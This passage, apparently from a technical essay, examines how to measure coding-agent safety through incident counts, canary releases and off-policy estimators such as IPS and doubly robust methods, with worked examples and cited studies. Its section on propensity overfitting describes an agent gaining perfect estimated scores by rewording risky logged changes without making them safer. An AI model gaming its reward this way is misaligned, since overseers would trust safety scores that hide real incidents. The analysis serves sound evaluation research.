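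Counting incidents gives a five-minute failure the same weight as an all-day outage. A company might reward lower total downtime instead, but a few very long incidents can make up most of that total. The Microsoft 365 outage lasted nearly 24 hours, as long as 143 ten-minute incidents. Suppose the standard deviation of incident lengths is three times their average, and the new agent halves the number of incidents without changing how long they last. Detecting the fall in total downtime then takes about ten times as many changes ($1+3^2$) as detecting the fall in the number of incidents, or 470,000 per agent.

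Average repair time is just as noisy. *Incident Metrics in SRE* (Davidovič, Google, 2021) simulated an improvement that shortened incidents at three companies by 10%. Although the improvement always worked, average repair time appeared to get worse in 38% of simulations for the company with 798 recorded incidents, 40% for the one with 350 and 20% for the one with 2,186. The percentages come from Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*, and the incident counts from conference slides on the USENIX website. A company with two incidents a month would need more than 14 years to record 350.

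Davidovič concluded that such averages are poorly suited to decisions about production incidents. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, thinks abandoning them would be a mistake and uses simulations to work out how many incidents a reliable comparison needs. Both positions lead to much the same advice for an agent with two incidents a month.

### Canary releases as experiments

Many companies already test each release with a canary deployment, which runs the old and new versions side by side. If the company chooses at random which machines or users get the new version, the difference in error rates is a good estimate of the release's immediate effect. A reward could use this difference instead of the raw error rate, which also depends on traffic and the age of the service.

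Rollouts are not always random. According to paddo, Amazon starts with one machine and a small region before moving to larger regions. The small region may have different users and lighter traffic. Netflix comes closer to an experiment by comparing the new and old versions statistically.

A canary release compares a change with the version before it. Comparing agents requires many changes from each, and a canary that handles a million requests still adds only one. If Agent B gets most of the risky tasks, more of its canaries will fail, even if the company chooses the canary machines at random. To compare the agents fairly, the company would also have to assign tasks to them at random.

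Canaries fail much more often than full releases, which makes differences between agents easier to detect. Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year, and its systems automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, or 18%. At that rate, about 220 releases per agent would be enough to detect a halving of the rollback rate. But Stripe has not disclosed how many of the rollbacks were false alarms. If half were, halving the real failures would lower the rate only to about 14%, and the experiment would need about 1,000 releases per agent.

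Canaries also end too early to catch slow faults. Vercel, a web hosting company, moves a release through four stages of six hours each. If incidents take 60 days to appear on average, as in the earlier example, fewer than 2% would appear in those 24 hours. Amazon takes most of a week, which is still far too short.

### Problems that remain after randomisation

Shared systems remain a problem under either kind of randomisation. If a new version overloads a database that the old version also uses, both groups slow down and the canary comparison shows little difference. The company can reduce this problem by assigning whole services to one agent or the other. But it may have only a few dozen services that are truly separate, and their incident rates may differ so much that the experiment has to run even longer.

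People can also reintroduce differences between the groups after tasks are randomly assigned. Reviewers may read a change more carefully if they know the new agent wrote it, so the company would have to hide which agent wrote each change. Managers may take a task back when the new agent seems to be struggling. If the company compares only released changes, it loses the benefit of randomisation, because an agent that abandons its hardest tasks will look safe. Counting incidents per assigned task avoids this, as long as the company also measures how much work each agent finishes.

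Assigning tasks by coin toss does not correct mistaken blame, reveal unrecorded incidents or make latent defects appear sooner. It can also harm users, because half of the risky work goes to an agent whose safety is still in doubt.

Random assignment of tasks shows which agent is safer on average, but training requires knowing which of the agent's decisions made the difference. To test a single habit, such as adding automatic retries, the company could have the agent add retries to a random half of the changes where they would make sense. Each habit would need its own comparison, usually a large one, and the company would have to keep releasing the version its engineers believe is worse.

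## Estimating a new agent's results from an old agent's logs

Experiments on real releases are slow, and each one tests only the options the company chose in advance. Off-policy evaluation uses records from past releases by one agent, the logging policy, to estimate how a different agent, the target policy, would have done. Where it works, a company can compare many agents without releasing their code.

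### What the log leaves out

Each record contains the situation the agent faced, the action it took, the probability that it would take that action (which statisticians call the propensity), and the reward. Researchers call such records logged bandit data, after one-armed bandits, or slot machines. The records include the reward only for the action the agent took, just as a gambler who pulls one lever doesn't learn what the others would have paid.

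Suppose an agent has made 10,000 changes and chose at random how to release each one. With probability 90% it shipped the change directly, and with probability 10% it put the change behind a switch, a setting that lets engineers turn the new code off without another release. It shipped exactly 9,000 changes directly and put 1,000 behind switches. Nine of the direct changes caused incidents, and none of the switched ones did. The company is considering a new policy that would ship 10% of changes directly and put 90% behind a switch.

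The log contains 9 incidents in 10,000 changes, which gives an incident rate of 0.09% for the old policy. The new policy's rate could be different, because most of the records describe direct releases, which the new policy would rarely make. A log of a million changes would only measure the old policy's rate more precisely.

### Reweighting the old results

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gives each record more weight if the target policy would take the recorded action more often than the logging policy did, and less if it would take it less often. Let $\pi_0(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the logging policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the same probability for the target policy, and let $y(s,a)$ be the expected number of incidents. The target policy's incident rate in situation $s$ is

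$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,y(s,a)=\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\,y(s,a)$$

The right side only multiplies and divides by $\pi_0$, but this turns it into an average over actions that the logging policy took. The log is a sample of those actions, so the company can estimate the rate from its $n$ records:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

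Here $y_i$ is 1 if change $i$ caused a recorded incident and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is its importance weight. In the example, a direct change has a weight of $0.1/0.9=1/9$ and a switched change has a weight of $0.9/0.1=9$. The estimate for the new policy is

$$\frac{9\times\frac19+0\times 9}{10{,}000}=0.01\%$$

With one incident among the 1,000 switched changes, it would be

$$\frac{9\times\frac19+1\times 9}{10{,}000}=0.10\%$$

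The old policy's rate would then also be 0.10%, so one incident determines whether the new policy looks nine times safer than the old one or no safer. Both logs are quite likely even if the switch doesn't make changes safer. If direct and switched changes both fail at a rate of 0.1%, about 37% of such logs will have no incident among the switched changes, and another 37% will have exactly one.

The usual margin of error does not reveal this. It is only ±0.007 percentage points when calculated from the log without a switched incident, although a run of 1,000 changes without an incident is compatible with a true incident rate as high as 0.3%. With one switched incident, the margin is ±0.18 points.

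### Three conditions

IPS is right on average if three conditions hold:

- Known propensities: the company has the correct probability of each action it recorded.
- Support: the logging policy had some chance of taking every action that the target policy would take.
- No unmeasured confounder: nothing missing from the recorded situation influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

An error in a propensity distorts the estimate most when the propensity is small, because the formula divides by it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) found that checking the propensities was one of the most critical steps in practice, as they report in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*. One of their tests compares how often an action appears in the log with how often it should appear. In the example, the company should find 1,000 switched changes, give or take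 about 60. If it finds 1,300, either the random choice or the record of it is faulty.

Errors also enter the logs when someone overrides the agent. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes how editors of the news site MSN sometimes locked an article in place after the algorithm had chosen a different one. Typical systems then record only the editors' choice. A code reviewer who removes a switch before release would create the same problem. The log would show a direct release with a 90% propensity, although the agent had chosen the switch.

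If nobody recorded the propensities, the company has to estimate them. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) showed that this can work even if no agent ever chose at random. For example, if one version of an agent always ships directly and the next always uses a switch, their combined log resembles that of a single agent choosing between the two at random. However, the tasks in both periods have to be alike, so this method has the same weakness as before-and-after comparisons.

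The support condition fails if the old agent never used a switch, and no amount of data can make up for that. The condition on confounders holds when the choice is random. It fails when engineers add a switch because a change looks dangerous and the log doesn't record what they saw. Logs from language models often have this problem. The 2026 paper *The Partial Testimony of Logs* notes that standard off-policy methods assume unconfounded outcomes, and it addresses cases in these logs where the choice of model is confounded.

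### Limiting the weights

Clipping puts a ceiling $M$ on the importance weights:

$$\hat V_{\text{clip}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min(M,w_i)\,y_i$$

With a ceiling of 5, one switched incident raises the estimate to 0.06% instead of 0.10%. The estimate is steadier but too low on average, because clipping reduces the weight of incidents that the target policy would cause more often. Strehl and colleagues consider this bias fairly mild, since their rewards are positive and clipping makes poorly explored actions look worse than they are. When the logged outcomes are incidents instead of rewards, the same bias makes those actions look safer than they are.

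*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) drops the records whose weights are above the ceiling and calculates how much of the target policy's behaviour those records represent. In the example, a ceiling of 5 removes every switched change, which is 90% of what the new policy would do. The company can then conclude only that the new policy's incident rate is between 0.01% and 90.01%. When the range is wide for this reason, the company needs a different experiment rather than a longer one. If the old agent had used the switch half the time, a single switched incident would have moved the ordinary IPS estimate by 0.018 points instead of 0.09.

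Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the example, the weights add up to $9{,}000\times\frac19+1{,}000\times 9=10{,}000$, the number of records, so the estimates stay at 0.01% and 0.10%. Self-normalisation helps when chance makes the total weight differ from the number of records. If 1,100 changes had gone behind a switch instead of 1,000, the weights would add up to about 10,889, and the IPS estimate of the share of the new policy's changes that cause no incident would be about 109%. Self-normalised estimates always stay within the possible range. They are slightly biased in small samples, but Swaminathan and Joachims show in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that they approach the true value as the log grows.

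This holds only with full support, meaning that the old agent sometimes took every action the new one might take. Suppose the old agent shipped all 10,000 changes directly and caused ten incidents, while the new agent would ship 10% directly and the rest behind a switch. Each record then has a weight of 0.1. IPS estimates an incident rate of 0.01% for the new agent, as if switched changes never caused incidents. The self-normalised estimate is 0.1%, as if they caused incidents as often as direct ones. The log contains no switched changes, so it provides no evidence for either figure. The average weight shows this gap, because it is 0.1 when it should be close to 1.

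### Adding a model of the outcome

The direct method avoids importance weights. The company fits a model $\hat y(s,a)$ that predicts how often each action leads to an incident, and applies it to the actions the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat y(s_i,a)$$

These estimates vary little, but any error in the model carries over into them. The error is often largest for the actions that matter most to the estimate. Strehl and colleagues give the example of a log with a million records of one action and a hundred of another. A model that can't fit both actions well will fit the common one at the expense of the rare one, even though the new policy may choose the rare one most of the time.

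The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted records to correct it. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, took the idea from survey statistics and applied it to policies:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V_{\text{DM}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\big(y_i-\hat y(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

To see why only one of its two ingredients has to be right, take a single action with a true incident rate of $y$ and a predicted rate of $\hat y$. Let $p$ be its true propensity and $\hat p$ the one the company uses. On average, the estimator gives

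$$\hat y+\frac{p}{\hat p}\,(y-\hat y)=y+(\hat y-y)\left(1-\frac{p}{\hat p}\right)$$

The last term is the error. It is the product of the model's error and the propensity's error, so it is zero if either of them is zero, and it can still be small when both are wrong. Suppose switched changes really fail at 0.1%, the model predicts 0.05%, and the company uses a propensity of 12.5% when the true one is 10%. The direct method is then off by 0.05 percentage points, IPS by 0.02 and the doubly robust estimator by 0.01. With a bad enough model, the doubly robust estimator does worse than IPS. If the model predicted 0.3%, the doubly robust estimate would be off by 0.04 points, twice as much as IPS.

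Dudík and colleagues compared the three methods on nine public classification datasets, hiding all but one randomly chosen outcome for each example. On the largest dataset, which has 20,000 examples in 26 classes, the typical error was 0.213 for the direct method, 0.049 for IPS and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator. They also estimated the average number of visits to a web portal from partial samples of about 3.9 million browser records. In that test, the doubly robust estimator's error was on average 13.6% lower than that of IPS.

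The table applies each method to the switch example. The model is based on older records and predicts incident rates of 0.1% for direct changes and 0.05% for switched ones.

| Method | No switched incident | One switched incident |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Self-normalised | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Direct method | 0.055% | 0.055% |
| Doubly robust | 0.01% | 0.10% |

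The direct method's estimates vary little because they don't use the new evidence. The doubly robust estimator gives the same answers as IPS because its model makes the same prediction for every switched change, and the correction exactly cancels that prediction. Even a model that used the true rates would remove only about a thousandth of the variance, since nearly all of it comes from which individual changes happen to fail. Removing more would require a model that predicts which changes will fail.

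All of these methods estimate how a policy would score on a given reward, but none can show that the reward is the right one. Lee and colleagues, who mainly use the doubly robust estimator, warn against the temptation to rank rewards, as well as policies, by these scores.

### Training on the log

A company can also train an agent on the log, by searching for the policy with the best estimated result. If $R_i$ is the reward for change $i$ and $g_i$ is again the direction that makes it more probable, the direction that improves the IPS estimate fastest is

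$$\nabla_\theta \hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,R_i\,g_i$$

This is the earlier policy gradient without a baseline and with an importance weight on each record. The procedure now searches a huge number of policies using one fixed set of records, so it can find policies whose estimates are wrong.

The simple reward of −1 for an incident and 0 otherwise is especially unsafe here. The best possible estimate is 0, and any policy that never repeats the nine logged actions that caused incidents will reach it. If an action is the full text of a change, the agent can write anything except those nine texts. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. They demonstrated it on a dataset with 22 possible labels per item, where the logging policy got 3.4 labels wrong on average. A policy trained with the equivalent of the −1 and 0 reward got 17.3 wrong, which is worse than guessing. Its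 average importance weight was 0.000, so it had learned to avoid almost everything in the log.

Rescaling the reward largely fixed this. With the equivalent of 0 for a failure and +1 for a success, actions missing from the log get the worst score instead of the best, and the trained policy got 2.2 labels wrong. But a policy can then inflate its score by giving too much probability to the actions in the log. Self-normalisation removes the dependence on the scale, and it reduced the error to 2.1 labels on both scales.

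Even with a suitable scale, some estimates are much less reliable than others. A policy close to the old one gets a fairly precise estimate, while one that relies on rarely logged actions may look good by luck. A search for the highest score tends to pick the lucky ones. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, therefore add a penalty for uncertainty and choose the policy that minimises

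$$\hat L(\pi)+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\text{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}$$

The first term is the clipped IPS estimate of the loss (the reward with its sign reversed). $\widehat{\text{Var}}(\pi)$ is the variance of the weighted losses across records, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective comes from an upper bound that the true loss is unlikely to exceed, so minimising it selects the policy with the best guarantee. On the 22-label dataset, the penalty reduced the number of wrong labels from 2.8 to 2.2. When the researchers made the logging policy almost deterministic, training did no better than always taking that policy's most likely action.

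The next table applies the penalty to the switch example, with no switched incident and $\lambda=1$. The penalties are in percentage points.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated incident rate | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Penalty with IPS | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| Penalty with self-normalisation | 0.03 | 0.003 |

With IPS, the penalty is far larger than the 0.08 points the new policy seems to gain, because the estimate counts a tenth of the log nine times. The company would therefore keep the old policy unless it set $\lambda$ below about 0.03. With self-normalisation, it would adopt the new policy immediately, because the penalty depends on how much the outcomes vary and no switched change has failed yet. One incident among the switched changes would raise this penalty to 0.09 points and make the old policy the better choice again. Swaminathan and Joachims choose $\lambda$ by testing on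 a quarter of the log, which in this example would contain about two incidents.

### Where these methods worked

Web companies developed most of these methods for news, search and advertising, where they could compare the estimates with live results. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested one method on logs from Yahoo's front page. Yahoo had shown some visitors articles chosen at random from a pool of about 20, and the log covered about 40 million events over ten days. To evaluate a different way of choosing articles, the method used only the events in which the new way would have picked the article that the visitor saw. This left about 19 of every 20 events unused, but the estimated click rates closely matched those of a live system on each day.

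Bottou and colleagues studied ads on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An ad needs a minimum score to appear above the search results, and for five weeks they multiplied that minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. From 22 million result pages, they estimated the number of ads, clicks and revenue that other minimums would have produced. Their estimates for a minimum about 18% lower closely matched the results from a separate group of live pages that used it. The random variation slightly increased the number of ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The estimates were much less certain for minimums outside the range they had tried.

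They extended that range by using what they knew about the system. Users see the ads but not the scores behind them, so two minimums that lead to the same page must produce the same clicks. Treating such minimums as one action gives each action a higher propensity and makes the weights less extreme. The switch example similarly treats the release method as the action and ignores the text of the change, which is reasonable only if both agents would write the same code.

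Li, Chen and colleagues tested the value of propensities on Bing's spelling corrector. They always kept the top suggestion and included each of the others with a probability between 10% and 90%. IPS estimates from one week's 15 million records closely matched the live results of another policy. A common shortcut, a plain average over the records where the two policies agreed, had a much larger error. The team then used the IPS estimates to select a new model, and a two-week A/B test confirmed that it was better than the existing one.

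The estimates were reliable because these systems chose from short lists or adjusted a single number, and their designers built in randomness and recorded the probabilities. Frequent rewards also helped. In one sample of Bing pages, users clicked the second prominent ad 6% to 8% of the time, whereas the coding agent in the example causes an incident about once in 1,000 changes. At 2,000 changes a month, that agent would need more than 900 years to produce as many records as the Bing advertising experiment.

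Under such conditions, evaluating policies from a log takes far less data than running separate experiments. Agarwal and colleagues cite a calculation that the data needed for 21 A/B tests is enough to evaluate a billion policies. They built a general service for this kind of learning at Microsoft, and one of its applications used a production metric as the reward. When a cloud machine stopped responding, the system chose how many minutes to wait before rebooting it, and the reward was the negative of the total downtime. Each choice was a single number from one to nine, and its result arrived soon after.

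Developers can apply this framework to language models if they reduce the models' behaviour to a choice among a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a health coach by the tool and style it chooses at each turn, and does not claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations. This is harder for a coding agent, because it makes thousands of choices in a single change and few of those changes will appear in a log more than once.

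## Where off-policy estimates fail for coding agents

Estimates from a coding agent's logs can go wrong because the importance weights become extreme, the logs lack the designs a new agent would use, training exploits those gaps, the recorded probabilities are inaccurate, or the software has changed since the logs were recorded.

### Weights that multiply

A change's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its importance weight is a product too. If $z_t$ is token $t$ and $h_t$ is again the context before it, a change of $T$ tokens has the weight

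$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(z_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(z_t\mid h_t)}$$

Suppose the logarithm of each ratio has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.05, which means that the new agent typically gives a token a probability within about 5% of the old agent's. If these log-ratios vary independently, their variances add up, and over 10,000 tokens the total is $10{,}000\times 0.05^2=25$. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate, is then approximately

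$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx n\,e^{-T\sigma^2}=n\,e^{-25}$$

That is one record in 72 billion, so an agent that makes 2,000 changes a month would need three million years to collect the equivalent of one record. The table gives the effective share of the log for other lengths and for a smaller difference between the agents.

| Tokens per change | $\sigma=0.01$ | $\sigma=0.05$ |
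|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 in 72 billion |
| 200,000 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in $10^{217}$ |

Real log-ratios aren't independent. An agent with a different style shifts many tokens in the same direction, which tends to make the weights even more extreme.

The resulting estimates may be wrong without looking strange. In the 10,000-token example, a typical record has a weight of about 0.000004. The weights average 1 only because of extremely rare records with enormous weights, which the log almost certainly doesn't contain. If both agents cause incidents at the same rate and the log has nine incidents in 10,000 changes, the IPS estimate for the new agent would typically be more than a thousand times too low. Almost any sufficiently different agent would therefore look safe. Self-normalisation corrects the total weight, but the result then depends on a handful of records,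 which probably had no incident.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) names this problem after the horizon, the number of steps in an attempt, and proposes weighting situations instead of whole attempts. In its example, an agent moves around a circle of positions. The old policy steps clockwise with some probability, and the new one steps anticlockwise with the same probability. If that probability is 60%, weighting whole attempts of 100 steps shrinks the effective sample to about one five-millionth of the actual sample. Weighting situations leaves about 86%, because both policies visit every position equally often and each step can be weighted by only the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that step.

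The remedy depends on the agent returning repeatedly to the same situations. A coding agent rarely does, because its situation includes everything it has read and written so far. The relative chance of the two agents reaching such a situation is therefore the product of all the earlier token ratios, which the method was meant to avoid.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially with the horizon under mild assumptions. Under further conditions, weighting situations, or weighting each reward only by the choices made before it, can slow this growth to roughly the square of the horizon. The paper also gives two-step examples in which these refinements increase the variance. When the only reward is an incident record, weighting by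 earlier choices gives the same estimate as ordinary importance sampling, because the agent chooses every token before the incident is recorded.

Language-model training usually avoids multiplying the ratios across tokens. PPO weights each token's update by that token's ratio alone, and it stops pushing the token's probability further once the ratio has moved too far from 1, typically by about 20%. This keeps the updates stable but biases them, because they are based on the situations the old agent encountered. A new agent that reads a different file at the start will face different choices from then on.

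This bias is small if the two agents behave almost identically over a whole attempt, but limiting how much they differ at each token doesn't guarantee that. *Train What You Deploy* (Li et al.) shows that an update that moves at most a share $\delta$ of the probability at any token can move up to $1-(1-\delta)^T$ of the probability over a response of $T$ tokens. With $\delta=0.1$, the setting in the paper's baseline, that bound is 99.5% after 50 tokens.

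Their alternative gives each session a total budget of 0.5. Models of two sizes trained this way solved 37 and 44 of 100 test tasks, against 34 and 41 with the baseline. Each figure comes from one training run, so the differences could easily be chance, although the smaller model also avoided a late collapse in its training reward. This budget is still very loose for rare incidents, because moving half of the probability could change the incident rate by up to 50 percentage points. To guarantee a change of less than 0.1 percentage points over 10,000 tokens, the average probability shift per token could be only one ten-millionth.

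### Designs the old agent never wrote

Suppose the old agent always made services exchange data through a shared database, and the new agent would use a message queue. The old agent's log contains no evidence about how often the queue would fail. A language model gives almost every text some probability, but the old agent might not write a queue even once in a million changes. Many systems also sample only from the most likely tokens, so all the others have a probability of exactly zero.

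As in the switch example, IPS in effect assigns a reward of 0 to every action the old policy never took, which is the best possible reward if an incident earns −1. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives an example in which a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's actions are ones the old policy never took, they may account for −0.6 of its average. IPS leaves them out, so the bad policy also appears to average −0.1, and training may select it even with unlimited data.

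They compared several replies on an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset:

- Forbidding unlogged actions did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best ones.
- Pessimism, which gives every unlogged action the worst possible reward, did somewhat better but still kept the new policy close to the log.
- Predicting the missing rewards with a model worked well until they gave the model too few input features.
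- Limiting the probability that the new policy may give to unlogged actions worked well without any such model, and it is the reply they recommend.

Two cautious ways to handle unlogged designs would each prevent most improvement in a coding agent. Pessimism would assume that every unlogged design causes an incident. The alternative is to limit how often the new agent uses such designs, but with rewards between −1 and 0, the error can be as large as the limit. To keep the error from exceeding an incident rate of 0.1%, the agent could use unlogged designs in at most 1 change in 1,000.

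The company would also struggle to enforce such a limit. Sachdeva and colleagues estimate the share of unlogged actions as one minus the average importance weight, which works when there are few possible actions. With long texts, the average weight in a log is usually close to zero even if the old agent could have written everything the new one would, so the company couldn't distinguish a new design from a rewording of the old one.

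Logs from several agents cover more designs. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers data collected in batches, where one batch might include actions 1, 2 and 3 and the next 1, 2 and 4, so that together they cover all four. But if no version of the agent has ever written the queue, someone has to try it. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes using the log for the actions it covers and experimenting only with the rest. A software company could do this by deliberately releasing the queue to a small canary group. This is probably the best way to fill the gap, although the canary would still miss faults that are slow to appear.

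### Perfect scores for leaving the log

In propensity overfitting, an agent gets a perfect estimated score by avoiding the logged changes that caused incidents. It can do this without writing safer code. For example, if a logged change charged customers twice because it retried a payment, the agent can write the same retry with a different variable name. The new text matches no record, so the estimate includes no incident.

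The problem shows up in the average importance weight, which should be 1. On four datasets, Swaminathan and Joachims found averages between 0.00 and 0.27 for policies trained with rewards equivalent to −1 for an incident and 0 otherwise. With rewards of +1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the averages were between 1.2 and 5.4 because the policies gave too much probability to logged actions.

Long texts also make the second error enormous. Suppose the old agent gave each token of a 10,000-token change a probability of 90%. If a new agent were certain to repeat the change, the change would have a weight of more than $10^{457}$, so one harmless change that the agent had memorised could outweigh everything else in the log.

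Self-normalisation brought the averages on the four datasets to between 0.82 and 0.98. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026), a paper on search and recommender systems, favours an additive correction instead. The usual form subtracts a constant $\beta$ from each reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

$$\hat V_\beta=\beta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(R_i-\beta)$$

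An agent that never repeats anything in the log has weights of zero, so its estimate is $\beta$. That is the perfect score if $\beta=0$, the old agent's average if $\beta=-0.001$, and the worst possible score if $\beta=-1$. Choosing $\beta$ therefore means assuming how well unreleased code would perform. A value near −1 is the safest choice for training because it stops the agent from gaining by taking actions that aren't in the log, but it brings back the drawbacks of pessimism.

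### Recorded probabilities that are wrong

Logged propensities can be wrong if they ignore the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. Suppose an agent decides with one token whether to put a change behind a switch, and at temperature 1 it would do so 10% of the time. If the company runs the agent at 0.7, the real probability is about 4%. If the log still records 10%, IPS gives each change behind a switch less than half the weight it should, and the estimate misses nearly 60% of the incidents those changes would cause.

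Transcripts introduce other errors. Li and colleagues describe how a production agent summarises its own context, writes to a memory, retries requests and starts sub-agents. In an ordinary log of the model's traffic, these steps look like the agent's work on the task. Rebuilding a prompt afterwards can also produce different tokens from those the model received. When Li and colleagues treated the whole recorded response as the agent's output, the gradient was 2.78 times as large as the correct one and nearly at right angles to it. They warn that such errors don't show up in reward curves.

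They solve this by having the training system generate every token, save its probability as it is generated, and exclude any text that the system cannot trace. In their measurements, the log-probabilities that the running and training systems computed for the same tokens still differed by about 0.009 to 0.024. If such differences varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, they would reduce the effective sample over 10,000 tokens to 1.8% of its actual size.

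A company may be unable to recover propensities that nobody saved. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists closed commercial models, deleted versions and hidden tokenizers as obstacles. Estimating the missing propensities is risky because, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), the quality of an off-policy estimate depends critically on how precisely researchers can reconstruct the old policy.

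Human review causes a different problem, because if a reviewer rewrites a line, neither agent's probabilities describe the text that reached production. The company can treat the agent's draft as the action and the review as part of what happens afterwards, and log the draft, its probability and any incident from the released version. This gives a valid estimate if reviewers would handle the new agent's drafts the same way, but they may read less carefully if the new agent writes twice as many.

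For logs in which the choice of model is confounded, *The Partial Testimony of Logs* draws on research that combines a large biased log with a smaller randomised sample. A company could create such a sample by assigning some tasks to models at random.

### Logs of software that has changed

Importance weights correct for a change of agent but not for a change in the software around it. The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the environment responds, including tool outputs and later failures. Let $E_0$ be the probability of the recorded responses when the company collected the log, and $E_1$ their probability today. The correct weight is

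$$w\times\frac{E_1}{E_0}$$

Standard methods assume that both agents face the same environment, so the second factor is 1 and drops out. If the company has since replaced hardware or moved traffic, the factor is no longer 1 and nobody knows its value.

Microsoft's July update, for example, would look harmless in a log that ended in October, even if the propensities were correct. Coding agents also change the environment themselves, making 2,000 changes a month in the earlier example.

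The company could use only recent records, but it would then have very few incidents. The last 90 days would contain 6,000 changes, which would eventually cause about six incidents. If incidents take 60 days to appear on average, only about three would have appeared so far. A longer log has more incidents but describes older software. The most practical response is to record the state of each service with every change and test whether estimates from older periods predict newer results, though a test based on three incidents would detect only the largest shifts.

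### A warning from intensive care

Medical records show how these failures combine even when each case involves only a few decisions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson et al., 2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, making an average of 13 decisions per stay. It received a reward of +100 at the end if the patient survived and −100 if not.

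In one study, researchers trained a treatment policy on part of the patient data and compared estimates of its value on the rest. Estimators without self-normalisation gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A model of patients' progress gave the policy a value of about 70, although a value of 50 would mean that nobody died and the doctors' actual value was about 30.

The more plausible estimators gave different results for which policy was best. A self-normalised doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, but not by a clear margin. A self-normalised estimator without a model favoured never giving fluids or blood-pressure drugs. This policy matched only the records of patients who had received neither, and those patients were less ill to begin with. Estimates from a coding log could be misleading in the same way, because a policy of never adding safeguards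 would match only the changes that nobody thought needed them.

Few records supported any of these estimates. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy, and those patients had unusually short stays. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched just 167 patients.

Some learned policies also recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured minimal treatment, which had hardly any recorded failures. Similarly, if engineers release every change to a company's payments service slowly and carefully, but that service still has the most incidents, an agent could learn to release such changes all at once.

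A simpler check was also misleading. Patients died least often when doctors gave doses close to those the learned policy recommended, which seemed to support the policy. But the same pattern appeared for a policy that chose doses at random. Companies should therefore be wary of judging a new agent by the incident rate of past code changes similar to its own.

### Coarser descriptions and simulated outcomes

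A company can avoid multiplying over tokens by describing each change with a few features. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, base the weights on an action's embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, instead of on the exact action:

$$w(e)=\frac{\pi(e\mid s)}{\pi_0(e\mid s)}$$

If the embedding $e$ recorded only the release method and whether the change added retries, the weights would be about as moderate as in the switch example. But the estimate is unbiased only if the embedding captures everything about the change that affects the outcome. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that people often can't define good embeddings by hand, so it takes them from inside a model trained to predict rewards. In its experiments, these learned embeddings did better than predefined ones. A software company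 with two incidents a month would have little data to train such a model.

Incidents also tend to depend on details that a short description leaves out. A payment retry that checks for duplicates may differ by a single line from one that doesn't. Similarly, Liu, Xiong and colleagues note that two text observations that differ only in a negation can have similar embeddings but lead to entirely different outcomes. The choice of description can also greatly change the resulting policy. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatments.

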